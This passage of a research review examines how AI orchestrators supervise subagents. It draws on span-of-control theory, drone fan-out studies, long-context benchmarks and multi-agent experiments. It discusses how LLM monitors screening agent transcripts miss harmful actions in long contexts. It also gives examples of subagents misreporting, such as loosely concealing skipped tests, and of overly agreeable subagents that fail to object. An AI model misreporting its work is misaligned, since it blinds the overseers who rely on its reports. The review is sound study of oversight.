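| Share surviving each handoff | 40% | 80% | 90% |
| Share reaching the top | 40% | 64% | 73% |
| Time for one round of reports | 100 minutes | 20 minutes | 14 minutes |

Here the deep hierarchy is faster and loses less, but it needs more than twice as many managers as the one with spans of 10. Small changes in the assumptions reverse both advantages. If halving the span raised the surviving share only from 80% to 85%, rather than to the break-even point of about 86%, the deep hierarchy would deliver 61% to the top, less than the flatter one. If each level also took a fixed ten minutes to organize its work, a round would take 40 minutes with spans of 10 and 44 with spans of 5. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn similarly conclude that adding levels can help or hurt overall.

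Spans can differ between levels. If a top manager has 5 managers who each have 20 workers, a round takes 25 minutes (5 plus 20). A round also takes 25 minutes with 20 managers who each have 5 workers, but that structure needs 21 managers in all instead of 6. Keren and Levhari found that, for this reason, spans should generally widen towards the bottom. As wages matter less and speed matters more, the best spans become more equal across levels, which fits evidence that armies have more uniform spans than businesses.

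Tarng and Chen questioned an earlier model's assumption that a manager's planning time grows in proportion to the span. They considered this too generous because coordination problems may grow faster than the group, and they cited Graicunas's count as a reason to use a steeper curve. Their own model also includes the time a job waits while managers are busy with earlier jobs. In it, more complex jobs call for narrower spans, and higher wages call for wider ones.

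Control may also change over time. In a simulation by van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, a manager with a slightly wrong picture of the work asks for slightly the wrong information, which makes the picture worse. Control collapsed suddenly in eight of ten runs of 100 decisions each. An earlier version of the model, in which the quality of the answers was proportional to the quality of the requests, produced no collapse. The researchers then changed that relationship, citing experiments on memory, so the result depends heavily on their choice. The same feedback seems possible for an orchestrator, because it decides what to ask its subagents based on what they have already reported.

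### Fan-out: one person and several robots

*Application of queuing theory to the "span of control"*, a study from the research organization RAND, treats the supervisor as the service point in a waiting line of workers. Research on people who direct several robots also measures capacity in time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined neglect time, *NT*, as how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. If each interaction takes a time *IT*, the number of robots that one person can manage, called fan-out, is

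*NT*/*IT* + 1.

With a neglect time of 10 minutes and interactions of 2 minutes, fan-out is 6. The operator spends minutes 0 to 2 on the first robot, minutes 2 to 4 on the second, and so on. The operator finishes with the sixth at minute 12 and returns to the first as its neglect time runs out.

A higher fan-out does not always mean that more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so the operator can neglect it for longer, which raises fan-out even though the robot achieves less. They also expected interactions to become harder as robots are added, because the operator has to remember the state of each one. If harder interactions take longer, the formula would overestimate capacity, because it treats *IT* as fixed.

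Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a vehicle waits for attention, *WT*:

*NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

In the example above, an average wait of 3 minutes would halve fan-out from 6 to 3. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. To measure both kinds of wait, researchers had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones, with one of four levels of software support. Vehicles waited 35 seconds on average for a busy operator and 264 seconds for one who had not noticed the problem. Failures to notice accounted for 63% of all waiting time when the mission needed few changes of plan and 72% when it needed many. Including these waits cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%.

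This is the closest any of these models comes to measuring supervision quality. But every operator had four drones, so the experiment tested the effect of a heavier workload, not a wider span. Only three people used each version of the software. One version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, and its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Even with that version, capacity was 36% lower than the original formula predicted.

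Fan-out is not a sharp limit in practice. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, cite human data in which performance per robot declined smoothly as teams grew. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found, by mathematical analysis and simulation, that the maximum team size is never below fan-out. This is probably compatible with Cummings and Mitchell's lower estimates, since a robot that sometimes waits can still add to a team's output. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) introduced a more accurate model than those based on neglect time.

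How fast the burden grows depends on the task as well as on the robots. Sycara and Lewis distinguish three cases:

- The effort is constant when one command serves any number of robots, for example when the operator marks an area on a map for all of them to search.
- It is proportional to the number of robots when each needs separate attention, for example to set its route.
- It grows faster than the number of robots when they depend on one another. If two robots push a box and one of them moves its corner, the operator has to correct the other, and then the first again.

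Writing a script to check every result takes an orchestrator the same effort however many subagents it oversees. The effort of reading reports grows in proportion to the number of subagents, and the effort of reconciling work that depends on other subagents' work can grow faster.

### From managers to AI delegation

*OrchVis* (2025) applies the reasoning about robots to AI agents. It starts from the finding that a person's effort grows at least in proportion to the number of groups the person coordinates directly, and proposes an orchestrator that supervises the agents and summarizes their work. This reduces the person's effort, but most of the supervision is still necessary, and the orchestrator now has to do it.

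In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper published in February 2026, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero apply span of control to the design questions of how many orchestrators a system needs for a given number of workers and how much oversight people and AI agents should provide. The second question includes how many agents a human expert can oversee reliably without excessive fatigue. They give no number and argue that the best span depends on the goal, the field, the complexity of the task and the abilities of everyone involved. Critical tasks may justify closer and more expensive oversight than routine ones.

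They cite Keren and Levhari for the tradeoff of cost against performance and reliability, although that model balances wages against delay. They also discuss how hard a result is to verify, which is more useful for an orchestrator. If a computer can formally check a proof or a program, the orchestrator need not trust the subagent that produced it, whereas open-ended research requires either trust or laborious oversight. Easy verification shortens the interaction time in the fan-out formula.

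Tomašev and colleagues also compare subagents to junior staff, who may not question a much more senior colleague. A subagent may likewise hesitate to challenge an orchestrator's request because its training has made it too agreeable. They also note that people carry out a range of instructions without thinking about them. If each agent in a chain does the same, a small misunderstanding at the top can spread down the chain. An orchestrator that relies on its subagents to object may therefore learn of fewer problems than a human manager would.

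### How far the analogy holds

*The AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development Manifesto* (2026) directly compares a supervising agent to a human manager who delegates to specialists. It also claims that separate contexts and session resets keep such a system working well no matter how large the project grows. None of the models above supports a claim that strong, and some of their terms apply to language models much better than others.

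A language model does not get fatigued, so given the same context, it works as well on its thousandth run as on its first. The closest equivalent is context rot, in which performance declines as the model has more text to read, regardless of how long it has been working. Unlike a human supervisor, an orchestrator can recover immediately by starting a new session from notes, but it loses whatever the notes leave out.

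Most of the personal relationships Graicunas counted have no counterpart among AI agents. In *Mozi* (2026), a drug discovery system, each worker has an isolated context window, so it cannot form an opinion of the other workers. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the orchestrator can create each subagent while the job is running, so the subagents are not a permanent group. With eight isolated subagents, only 8 of the 1,080 relationships given by Graicunas's formula remain. The subagents' results can still conflict, which adds 28 pairs to compare, so his exception for independent work still applies even though his formula does not. If subagents can send each other messages, some of the cross relationships return.

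**Interaction time** clearly corresponds to the time an orchestrator spends on one step of its work, which *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) describes as writing a directive, delegating it and processing the subagent's long output. If a subagent works for 10 minutes and the orchestrator needs 10 seconds to read its report and assign the next task, fan-out is 61. A finished subagent can also wait for attention with little harm, unlike a drone approaching a danger zone.

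But the fan-out formula assumes that the supervisor's attention is fully free again after each interaction, whereas each report stays in the orchestrator's context. With 61 subagents, a report arrives every 10 seconds, so the orchestrator in the earlier example, which had room for 90 reports, would run out of space in 15 minutes. On a long job, the orchestrator is therefore limited by accumulated text, which the formula leaves out.

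In the drone experiment, a vehicle in trouble waited until the operator noticed it, so inattention caused a delay. An anomaly that an orchestrator misses may never be discovered, so a model of orchestrators needs a miss rate instead of a waiting time.

Williamson's term for the loss at each level carries over best to AI agents, because an orchestrator in the middle of a hierarchy condenses its subagents' reports before passing them up. The loss comes from this rewriting, so software can avoid it by passing an instruction or a test result through five levels word for word, which Bartlett's volunteers could not do.

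The losses are also easier to repair among agents. The economists Marris and Mueller argued that effective monitoring could correct errors between levels. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn disagreed, saying that a copy cannot be more faithful than the original. But among agents the original is often still available as a transcript, so an orchestrator at the top can skip the middle layer and read it. Experiments on hierarchical summarization can measure how much detail summaries lose in practice.

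**Incentives.** The economists Calvo and Wellisz argued that loss of control need not limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when someone is checking their work. Their argument assumes that employees work harder because they might be caught slacking. A subagent that exists for a single task has no wage or job to lose, so random checks on its work would find faults but probably prevent few of them.

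**Wages.** For a supervising agent, the equivalent of a manager's wage is the price of the tokens it uses. In Tarng and Chen's model, lower wages make narrower spans worthwhile, so if supervising agents are cheap, it would make sense to use more of them, each with fewer subagents. But the model doesn't include a cost for the anomalies lost at each added level.

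## Long-context tests: what models overlook when the input grows

Nobody can predict from theory how steeply a language model's reading declines as its context fills, so researchers measure it. They give a model a long text and a question with a known answer, then repeat the test with more text. The text lengths correspond roughly to team sizes. An orchestrator that has 20,000 tokens in use and receives a 2,000-token report from each subagent reaches 60,000 tokens with 20 subagents, 256,000 with 118 and a million with 490.

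Most of these tests measure how well a model can use documents, and only some resemble supervision. Supervision is easiest when the supervisor knows exactly what to look for. Noticing that something is missing or judging what all the reports mean together is harder, and spotting a problem nobody has mentioned is probably hardest.

### Finding what the question names

In the best-known test, the model must answer a question about one sentence (the "needle") hidden in a long, unrelated text (the "haystack"). *Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that models used facts at the start or end of a long input better than facts in the middle. *RULER* (Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) added harder artificial tasks, such as finding the most common words in a long list of random nouns.

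Models now get almost full marks on the simple needle test. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested whether they still do under slightly more realistic conditions. Chroma makes search software for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts are unreliable, but it published the code for its experiments. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, at eight input lengths, up to each model's limit. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the needle was a sentence recommending writing every week. The haystack consisted of essays or research papers. The needle and the question stayed the same as the haystack grew, so a harder question could not explain a lower score on a longer text.

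Accuracy fell with length in every experiment. The researchers wrote eight needles for each question, some worded much like the question and others only loosely related to it. In short texts, the better models found even the loosely related needles. As the text grew, accuracy fell faster on these than on the closely worded ones. The needle's position made no notable difference, so this test did not reproduce the lower accuracy for information in the middle of the input.

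Chroma then added distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but do not answer the question. One gave the best advice from a college professor, and another gave the worst advice from the classmate. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and distractors did more harm in longer texts. Claude models often replied that they could find no answer, whereas GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. For an orchestrator, reporting no answer is the safer failure, because it gives somebody a reason to look again.

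Subagents' reports are likely to contain both loose wording and distractors. Suppose an orchestrator checks whether any subagent skipped tests. "I skipped the tests" is easy to find, but a subagent may word this loosely and write that it "ran the quick subset". Another may introduce a distractor by mentioning that an earlier version of the program skipped its tests.

OpenAI's MRCR test consists almost entirely of distractors. In a long conversation, the user makes several similar requests, such as asking for poems on the same topic, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the second. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports scores for the version with eight of these similar requests, called needles. The model GPT-6 Astra is a predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra.

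The nearest comparable scores for Claude are on GraphWalks, a test whose input lists the links in a network of randomly named points. In the breadth-first version, the model explores outwards from a starting point, and in the parents version it names every point that links to a given one. Agentpedia, a website about AI models, quotes the scores from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which reports long-context results mainly for Mythos 5.

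| Test | Input length in tokens | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight needles | 256,000 to 512,000 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 91.5% | GPT-6 Astra: 100% |
| MRCR, eight needles | 512,000 to 1 million | GPT-5.6 Sol: 73.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 96.3% |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first | 256,000 | Claude Opus 4.8: 85.9 | Claude Mythos 5: 91.1 |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first | 1 million | Claude Opus 4.8: 68.1 | Claude Mythos 5: 79.4 |
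| GraphWalks, parents | 1 million | Claude Opus 4.8: 83.3 | Claude Mythos 5: 97.5 |

At the longest MRCR lengths, the shortfall dropped from 26.2 points to 3.7 between the two OpenAI models. Willison suggested that OpenAI may have overcome one of the field's lasting problems. That seems right for finding an item that the question describes, at least for the model with the 3.7-point shortfall. On GraphWalks breadth-first search, Mythos 5 still scores 12 points lower at a million tokens than at 256,000. Chroma points out that a longer GraphWalks input also contains a larger network to search, which makes that drop harder to interpret. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as staying focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks. This focus helps an orchestrator finish a job, but it is a different ability from noticing faults in other agents' work.

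### Using what the model has found

An orchestrator can find the right passage and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated these two steps in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems that models usually solve, put the facts at the start of the input and the question at the end, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays in between. In the simplest task, the model was given the values of 50 variables and had to add three of them. The other tasks were school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and programming.

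In a separate run, the models had to recite the facts and the question, and a single wrong character counted as a failure. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as when the input contained only the problem. But its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%.

The researchers also replaced the essays with blank space, which should hardly distract a model. With about 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o still got every sum right but lost 7 points on school mathematics, while Gemini gained 6 points on the same problems. Claude 3.5 dropped 68 points on the multiple-choice questions, to about 15%. Random guessing among four options would earn 25%, so many of its replies probably did not choose an option. With results this uneven, an average loss would be a poor guide to any one model's performance.

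In another experiment, the researchers masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question. Accuracy still fell by a similar amount, so attention dilution cannot have caused this drop. The long distance between the facts and the question may have contributed, but it does not account for the whole loss, because accuracy also fell when the facts came after the filler, directly before the question.

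GPT-4o's score on RULER rose by up to 4% when it first recited the relevant evidence and then answered from that recitation in a new, short prompt. An orchestrator could similarly copy the key lines of a report into a fresh context before judging them. The models in these experiments are several generations old, so the loss from long inputs may be quite different today. The experiments also measure problem solving rather than the ability to notice anomalies, although catching many anomalies, such as a total that does not match its parts, requires both.

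### Noticing what is missing

If six of 200 results never arrive, the orchestrator has no faulty sentence to find. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice missing text. It gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. In one example, the original contains the sequence 117, 121, 125, 129, 133 and the copy has 117, 125, 129, 133, so the correct answer is 121. Other documents were poems and sets of changes to computer code. The 4,302 items averaged only 5,000 tokens, about the length of two or three subagent reports.

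The score, called F1, combines the share of missing lines that the model names (recall) with the share of its named lines that really are missing (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose 30 lines are missing and a model names 40, of which 24 are correct. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 60% and its F1 is 69%. A model that copied out the whole original would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 10% and its F1 18%. F1 is closer to a measure of supervision quality than most long-context scores because both misses and false alarms lower it, although it does not show the two separately.

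| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

No model scored above 40 on code changes, the material most like what a coding orchestrator handles. To check whether the difficulty was in comparing two documents, Fu and colleagues tested three models on poems and code with lines from Harry Potter inserted, at the same rate as lines had been removed in the original task. All three models scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code. Their scores on omissions were 56.9% lower on average than their scores on insertions.

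The researchers suspect that attention is responsible, because a gap contains no token for the model to attend to. When they put a marker wherever they had removed a line, scores rose by 35.7% on average. An orchestrator's software can likewise mark the results of failed subagents as errors instead of deleting them.

Reasoning helped less than the markers did. It raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.9% but used about 8,000 extra tokens per item, more than the documents contained. In the bandwidth model, finding an item that is in one list but not in another is one of the hard problems, so long reasoning is to be expected.

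Input length affected scores less consistently than it did in needle tests. In a further experiment on three models, Fu and colleagues varied both length and the share of missing lines. On average, length explained about 55% of the variation in scores for poems, 19% for number sequences and 8% for code. Scores on poems fell as inputs grew, even below 5,000 tokens.

Scores also tended to be lower when fewer lines were missing. The researchers think that models find it easier to reproduce a long missing block than many scattered lines. Some of the effect may also come from how the score is calculated. Five false alarms lower precision to 91% if the model also correctly names 50 missing lines, but to 50% if it correctly names only five. Either explanation is a problem for an orchestrator, since presumably only a small share of subagents fail to return their results, such as six out of 200, or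 3%.

All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. An orchestrator that has the complete list can avoid the problem with a short script if it thinks to run one.

### Adding up evidence from the whole text

Sometimes each report looks acceptable on its own, and the problem is visible only when the reports are taken together. It isn't unusual for one subagent to need three attempts to install a program, but if 60 out of 100 did, something is probably wrong with the shared setup. To notice this, the orchestrator has to classify every report and keep count.

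*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability, called aggregation, in two settings. The artificial one strings together short texts from classification datasets, each labelled with a date and a user number. A model has to work out, for example, which category is the most common, or whether a category became more frequent after a certain date. The inputs range from 1,000 to 4 million tokens, with 400 questions at each length. Each text is easy to classify on its own, and the researchers removed any that two weaker models both misclassified.

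The realistic setting uses transcripts of a show in which people play the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons. The questions are about dice rolls and spells, which fans had counted by hand. One episode averages 55,000 tokens, and the longest inputs join 24 episodes into 1.3 million tokens. Numerical answers get partial credit in both settings. An answer off by one scores 75%, and one off by five scores 24%.

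A single episode is almost as long as the context of an orchestrator with 20 subagents in the example above. With one episode as input, GPT-5 scored about 59% and Claude Sonnet 4 about 51%. On Oolong as a whole, most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens.

The models mostly had trouble picking out the relevant items and totalling them, rather than reading each item correctly. When Bertsch and colleagues supplied the correct category with every text, scores for four models rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points. If small classification errors had been accumulating, the gain should have been larger on longer inputs, but it was not consistently larger.

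Many of the failures at 256,000 tokens were easy to see because the model gave no answer. In the artificial setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its reasoning allowance before giving an answer on 64% of the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro did so on 45%. At 512,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's rate of running out fell to 11.8%, which the researchers could not explain. GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions at 256,000 tokens and got 44.5% of those right, or about 37% of all questions. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32%, often describing the task as impossible, and got 52.8% of those right, or about 17% of all questions.

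GPT-5.2 therefore scored lower than its predecessor, although it was somewhat more accurate when it did answer. The lower score is not entirely a disadvantage for a supervisor, because an orchestrator that flags a set of reports as too large to judge gives its user a chance to divide the set, whereas a wrong total may go unnoticed. GPT-5.2 also did very well on MRCR, so a high score for finding items is weak evidence that a model can aggregate them. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect MRCR results therefore cannot establish that it is much better at aggregation, although it may be.

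GPT-5-nano did better with high reasoning effort than with low on short inputs, but beyond 64,000 tokens there was little difference. The researchers suggest that the model has room to write down a category for every item when the input is short, but runs out of space when it is long. DeepSeek-R1 apparently tried to label everything anyway. It scored worse than random guessing in the artificial setting, and over half its reasoning records contained no answer.

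In the realistic setting, GPT-5 did worse with search tools than when it read the transcripts directly. With up to five rounds of keyword search and code execution, its score was 16 points lower on one episode and 18 points lower on two. Keyword search is a poor way to count events that people describe in many different words, sometimes long after they happened. The artificial setting is much easier to automate because a program could have a model label each text separately and then count the labels, an idea related to recursive reading methods. An orchestrator can benefit in the same way if its subagents report in fixed fields, such as the number of tests run and attempts made. If they reported in free prose, it would face the same difficulty as GPT-5 did with the game transcripts.

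### Noticing what nobody asked about

All these tests give the model a question that defines what counts as an answer, but an orchestrator receives a subagent's report without such a question. Bansal and colleagues came closer to this situation in their bank-log experiment, but they still told the models that there was an anomaly to name.

Two earlier results suggest that it matters whether a model has a specific question as it reads. Chroma found that accuracy declines faster as the input grows when the needle's wording is less like the question's. An orchestrator that asks only whether everything looks right has a question that resembles no particular fault, so its accuracy may decline especially fast. This is an extrapolation, since Chroma's models always had a specific question. When Fu and colleagues moved the instructions to after the documents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 78.8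 to 66.1 on poems, but by less than a point on number sequences and code. With the instructions last, a model has to read the documents before it knows its task. Similarly, an orchestrator that begins to suspect a fault only after the last report has read the earlier ones without knowing what to look for.

A reader can miss a fault it is able to recognize if it doesn't think to check for it. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, found that telling nine models what to check raised their average accuracy at judging short transcripts from 58.9% to 83.8%. Writing a checklist before the reports arrive is therefore an easy precaution, though it helps only with the kinds of fault its writer expected.

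Developers also use language models to screen transcripts of agents' work for harmful behaviour. Screening is the closest of these tasks to unprompted supervision and directly tests noticing, because the instructions name only broad categories and the model must spot the particular action itself. Three frontier models from early 2026 missed harmful actions 2 to 30 times more often when the transcript also contained 800,000 tokens of ordinary activity. Another study found that longer inputs harm some models' performance much more than others'. Anyone choosing a model as an orchestrator should therefore test it at the context length it will handle, because neither its score on short inputs nor another model's score at that length reliably predicts how it will perform.

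### From one reader to a working orchestrator

Bad results on these tests are more informative than good ones. A model that cannot find a named item among 500,000 tokens is very unlikely to notice an unnamed fault of the same kind there. But if it finds the item every time, that may be largely because it was told what to look for.

The needle tests and MRCR do not measure how often a model raises false alarms. They always contain something to find, so a model can get a perfect score while assuming that every input does. An orchestrator mostly reads sound reports, and these tests cannot show how often it would object to them.

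The length of a context and the number of reports in it can also vary independently. A context of 40,000 tokens could hold 20 reports of 2,000 tokens or 80 reports of 500, and the 80 reports have nearly 17 times as many pairs that might conflict. Tests that add filler change only the length. Oolong's artificial setting imitates a growing team better, since nearly every added text matters to the answer, but the amount of counting also grows with the length.

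An orchestrator's context also builds up over time, which may have two effects that these tests don't measure because they present the whole text at once. The orchestrator can judge each report as it arrives, when it is the most recent thing in the context, so it may overlook less than models do in the tests. But its earlier verdicts stay in the context, so if it accepted a faulty report at the start, it may treat that report as settled when a later one contradicts it.

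These tests don't measure the information lost in compaction, because they keep the full text in the context window. OpenAI has introduced an experimental alternative to compaction for GPT-6 Astra in Codex. The model keeps notes when its context window fills, and it can search the earlier windows for requirements or test results that the notes omit. Recovering a forgotten detail then becomes a needle-in-a-haystack search, which current models are good at, but the orchestrator still needs some reason to search for it.

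No reading test covers anomalies that subagents leave out of their reports. Suppose an orchestrator noticed 96.3% of the anomalies in the reports it received, which is GPT-6 Astra's score on the longest MRCR inputs. That is a generous assumption for unprompted noticing. If the reports included 80% of all anomalies, the orchestrator would catch 77% of the total, or 80% with perfect reading. Better reading could therefore add only 3 points, and the other 20 would depend on what the subagents reported or on somebody opening the transcripts.

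## Experiments with orchestrators and their subagents

In experiments with working teams, an anomaly can be lost either because a subagent leaves it out of its report or because the orchestrator misses it when reading the report. These experiments are harder to interpret than reading tests, because most record only whether the team succeeded.

### Teams with and without an orchestrator

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team structure and task set. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The six task sets covered financial analysis, web research, office work, crafting items in Minecraft, fixing software bugs and running command-line jobs.

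In an independent team, three agents worked separately, and the software joined their answers without comparing them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigned work to three subagents and read what they returned, for up to five rounds. The other two structures let agents message each other directly. Every system had the same budget, on average 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, so a team could not do better simply by using more tokens.

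| | Single agent | Independent team | Team with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 46.6% | 37.0% | 46.3% |
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 27.7 |
| Trace-level error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 4.4 |
| Logical contradictions | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% |
| Omitted context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% |

The averages combine very different results across tasks. On financial analysis, the orchestrator's team completed 63.1% of tasks and a single agent 34.9%, since one subagent could read company filings while another followed the news. In Minecraft, the team completed 28.2% and the single agent 56.8%, because each crafting step depends on the one before and dividing the job mostly added messages between agents. The orchestrator's team also took 285% more turns than a single agent.

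The error amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work results from coordination failures. The higher figure does not mean that an independent team makes 17 times as many mistakes. Kim and colleagues also compared the share of tasks that failed, and found that teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

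The last two rows of the table come closer to measuring supervision. Teams with an orchestrator contradicted themselves less often and lost track of fewer established facts, which the researchers attribute to the orchestrator checking its subagents' reasoning before combining it. That explanation is plausible, but these teams also divided the work differently and had several rounds to finish it. Nobody counted how many contradictions reached the orchestrator or how many it stopped.

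The study provides little evidence about team size. The researchers fitted a regression to predict success across all 260 combinations, in which teams had at most four agents. Neither the number of agents (*p* = 0.49) nor error amplification (*p* = 0.66) had a significant effect of its own, but this is weak evidence that they don't matter. Error amplification took only five values, one for each structure, and the researchers applied the same value to every task set, so the regression could hardly separate its effect from those of the structures' other differences. It could hardly isolate the effect of the number of agents either.

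They also report that using a team stops helping once a single agent can complete about 45% of the tasks. The regression term behind this rule was significant (*p* = 0.004), but not after correcting for the similarity of results within a task set (*p* = 0.105). However, the rule held in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set on software bugs and command-line jobs.

In a smaller experiment, teams of up to nine agents ran on two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and then got worse. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, working under an orchestrator, gained little from having more than five agents. A limit on supervision could produce this pattern, but so could the fixed budget of 4,800 tokens, because larger teams take more turns and have fewer tokens for each one. A single agent has about 670 tokens per turn, and a four-agent team with an orchestrator has about 170.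 The researchers' fitted curve predicts that ten agents would take 157 turns, leaving 31 tokens per turn, too few to review anything. In Claude Code or Codex, each subagent has its own context window, so the tokens available grow with the team.

### A better orchestrator or better subagents

If overlooked faults were what mainly held teams back, a more capable orchestrator should help more than more capable subagents. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. Their orchestrator directed three subagents, which searched the web, ran code and read files. All the agents were Qwen3 models, whose size is measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

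On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, a team of 8-billion-parameter models answered 12.7% correctly without written reasoning. The score rose to 15.8% with reasoning turned on only in the subagents, 23.0% with it on only in the orchestrator, and 24.8% with it on in both. When the orchestrator reasoned, the size of its subagents hardly mattered. The team scored 23.0% with 1.7-billion-parameter subagents and 23.6% with subagents almost 19 times as large.

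The gain seems to have come more from planning than from checking. The orchestrator made 1.1 tool calls per question when it reasoned, compared with 2.7 when it didn't, so reasoning left it with fewer results to check.

Kim and colleagues, by contrast, got better results when the stronger model was the subagent. They paired a strong and a weak model from the same company on web research and tried each in both roles. GPT-5 directing the much smaller GPT-5 nano scored 19%, and the reverse arrangement scored 21%. In the same order, the scores were 37% and 42% for two Claude models and 18% and 23% for two Gemini models. Any one of these differences is small enough to be chance, but all three are in the same direction.

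The two experiments may disagree because their subagents had different jobs. Żywot and colleagues gave theirs narrow assignments, such as running a search, and left the difficult decisions to the orchestrator. In the web research experiment, subagents had to follow leads across many pages on their own. The stronger model would then help most in the role that has the hardest work. Neither experiment counted the faults that the orchestrator noticed, and a stronger subagent also leaves fewer faults to notice.

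### What gets lost in combining results

In SwarmBench, the August 2026 test of orchestrating models, the models were weakest at combining results, especially on two of the eight tasks, writing long surveys from several papers and filling in tables from web searches. Gao and colleagues told the language model that graded the orchestrators to reward comparing subagents' outputs and to mark down trusting one subagent despite conflicting evidence. The score for combining results therefore partly measures whether an orchestrator notices conflicting evidence.

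The grades agreed reasonably well with a human annotator's, with a correlation of 0.73 for combining results. But each orchestrator chose how many subagents to start, so the benchmark cannot show whether larger teams made combining results harder.

Gao and colleagues also tried to improve the orchestrators by giving them notes from earlier runs, which described workflows, gave practical tips and profiled each available subagent model's strengths and weaknesses. With these notes, GPT-5.4's score rose from 48.2 to 54.7 on the surveys and from 10.0 to 16.4 on tracing system failures. Removing the profiles lowered performance most. Information about a subagent's weaknesses may have led the orchestrator to treat its reports more skeptically, but the gain could equally have come from giving that subagent easier work.

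Another measure of the loss is how often a team discards a correct answer that one of its agents gave. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites a result of this kind from Tian and colleagues (2025). On a set of difficult science questions, at least one agent was right 95.5% of the time, but the orchestrated team was right only 87.4% of the time. The team probably could not have closed all of this 8-point gap, because the questions are multiple-choice and an agent may be right by luck, with nothing in its answer to distinguish it from the others.

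### Planted faults

OrchestraBench, also from August 2026, plants known faults and records whether the work recovers. The job is a chain of calculations, each using the result of the one before. The researchers introduced each fault through the prompts and counted a recovery when the final number was correct. They then repeated the experiment with the same calculations presented as a loan application passing through four offices. Each figure below comes from 30 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

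| Planted fault | Recovered, plain arithmetic | Recovered, loan application |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| An instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| Earlier context contains false information | 0% | 0% |
| Two subagents' outputs conflict | 0% | 0% |
| A step runs too early | 0% | 0% |

When a tool failed, the model did the sum itself. It never recovered from the last three faults, and retrying only repeated the error. Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better on conflicting outputs, recovering in 10% of runs.

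Faults also spread further in longer chains. After a fault in the first step, the average number of later steps with wrong results rose from 0.9 in a three-step chain to 4.7 in a seven-step chain. These averages exclude tool failures, which never spread. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most of this increase follows from the design, because every step takes its input from the one before.

When the researchers told the model to detect and correct anomalies and gave it a trustworthy copy of the previous step's result, it recovered from 67% of the hidden faults. With the same instructions but no trustworthy copy, it recovered from 8%, no better than without the instructions. Telling an orchestrator to look for errors may therefore achieve little if it has nothing to check the work against.

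In OrchestraBench, a single agent carried out every step, and the "subagents" whose outputs conflicted existed only in its prompt, so the benchmark does not really test teams. A recovery rate of 0% also does not necessarily mean the agent was inattentive. Even a perfectly attentive reader will accept a false number if it looks as plausible as the true one and there is no second source.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, is the second source. It describes an experiment in which an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, in a world it could not see. The agent relied on four scouts, scripted programs that each reported on part of that world. One scout gave false reports at a fixed rate about things that affected the decisions, and nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable.

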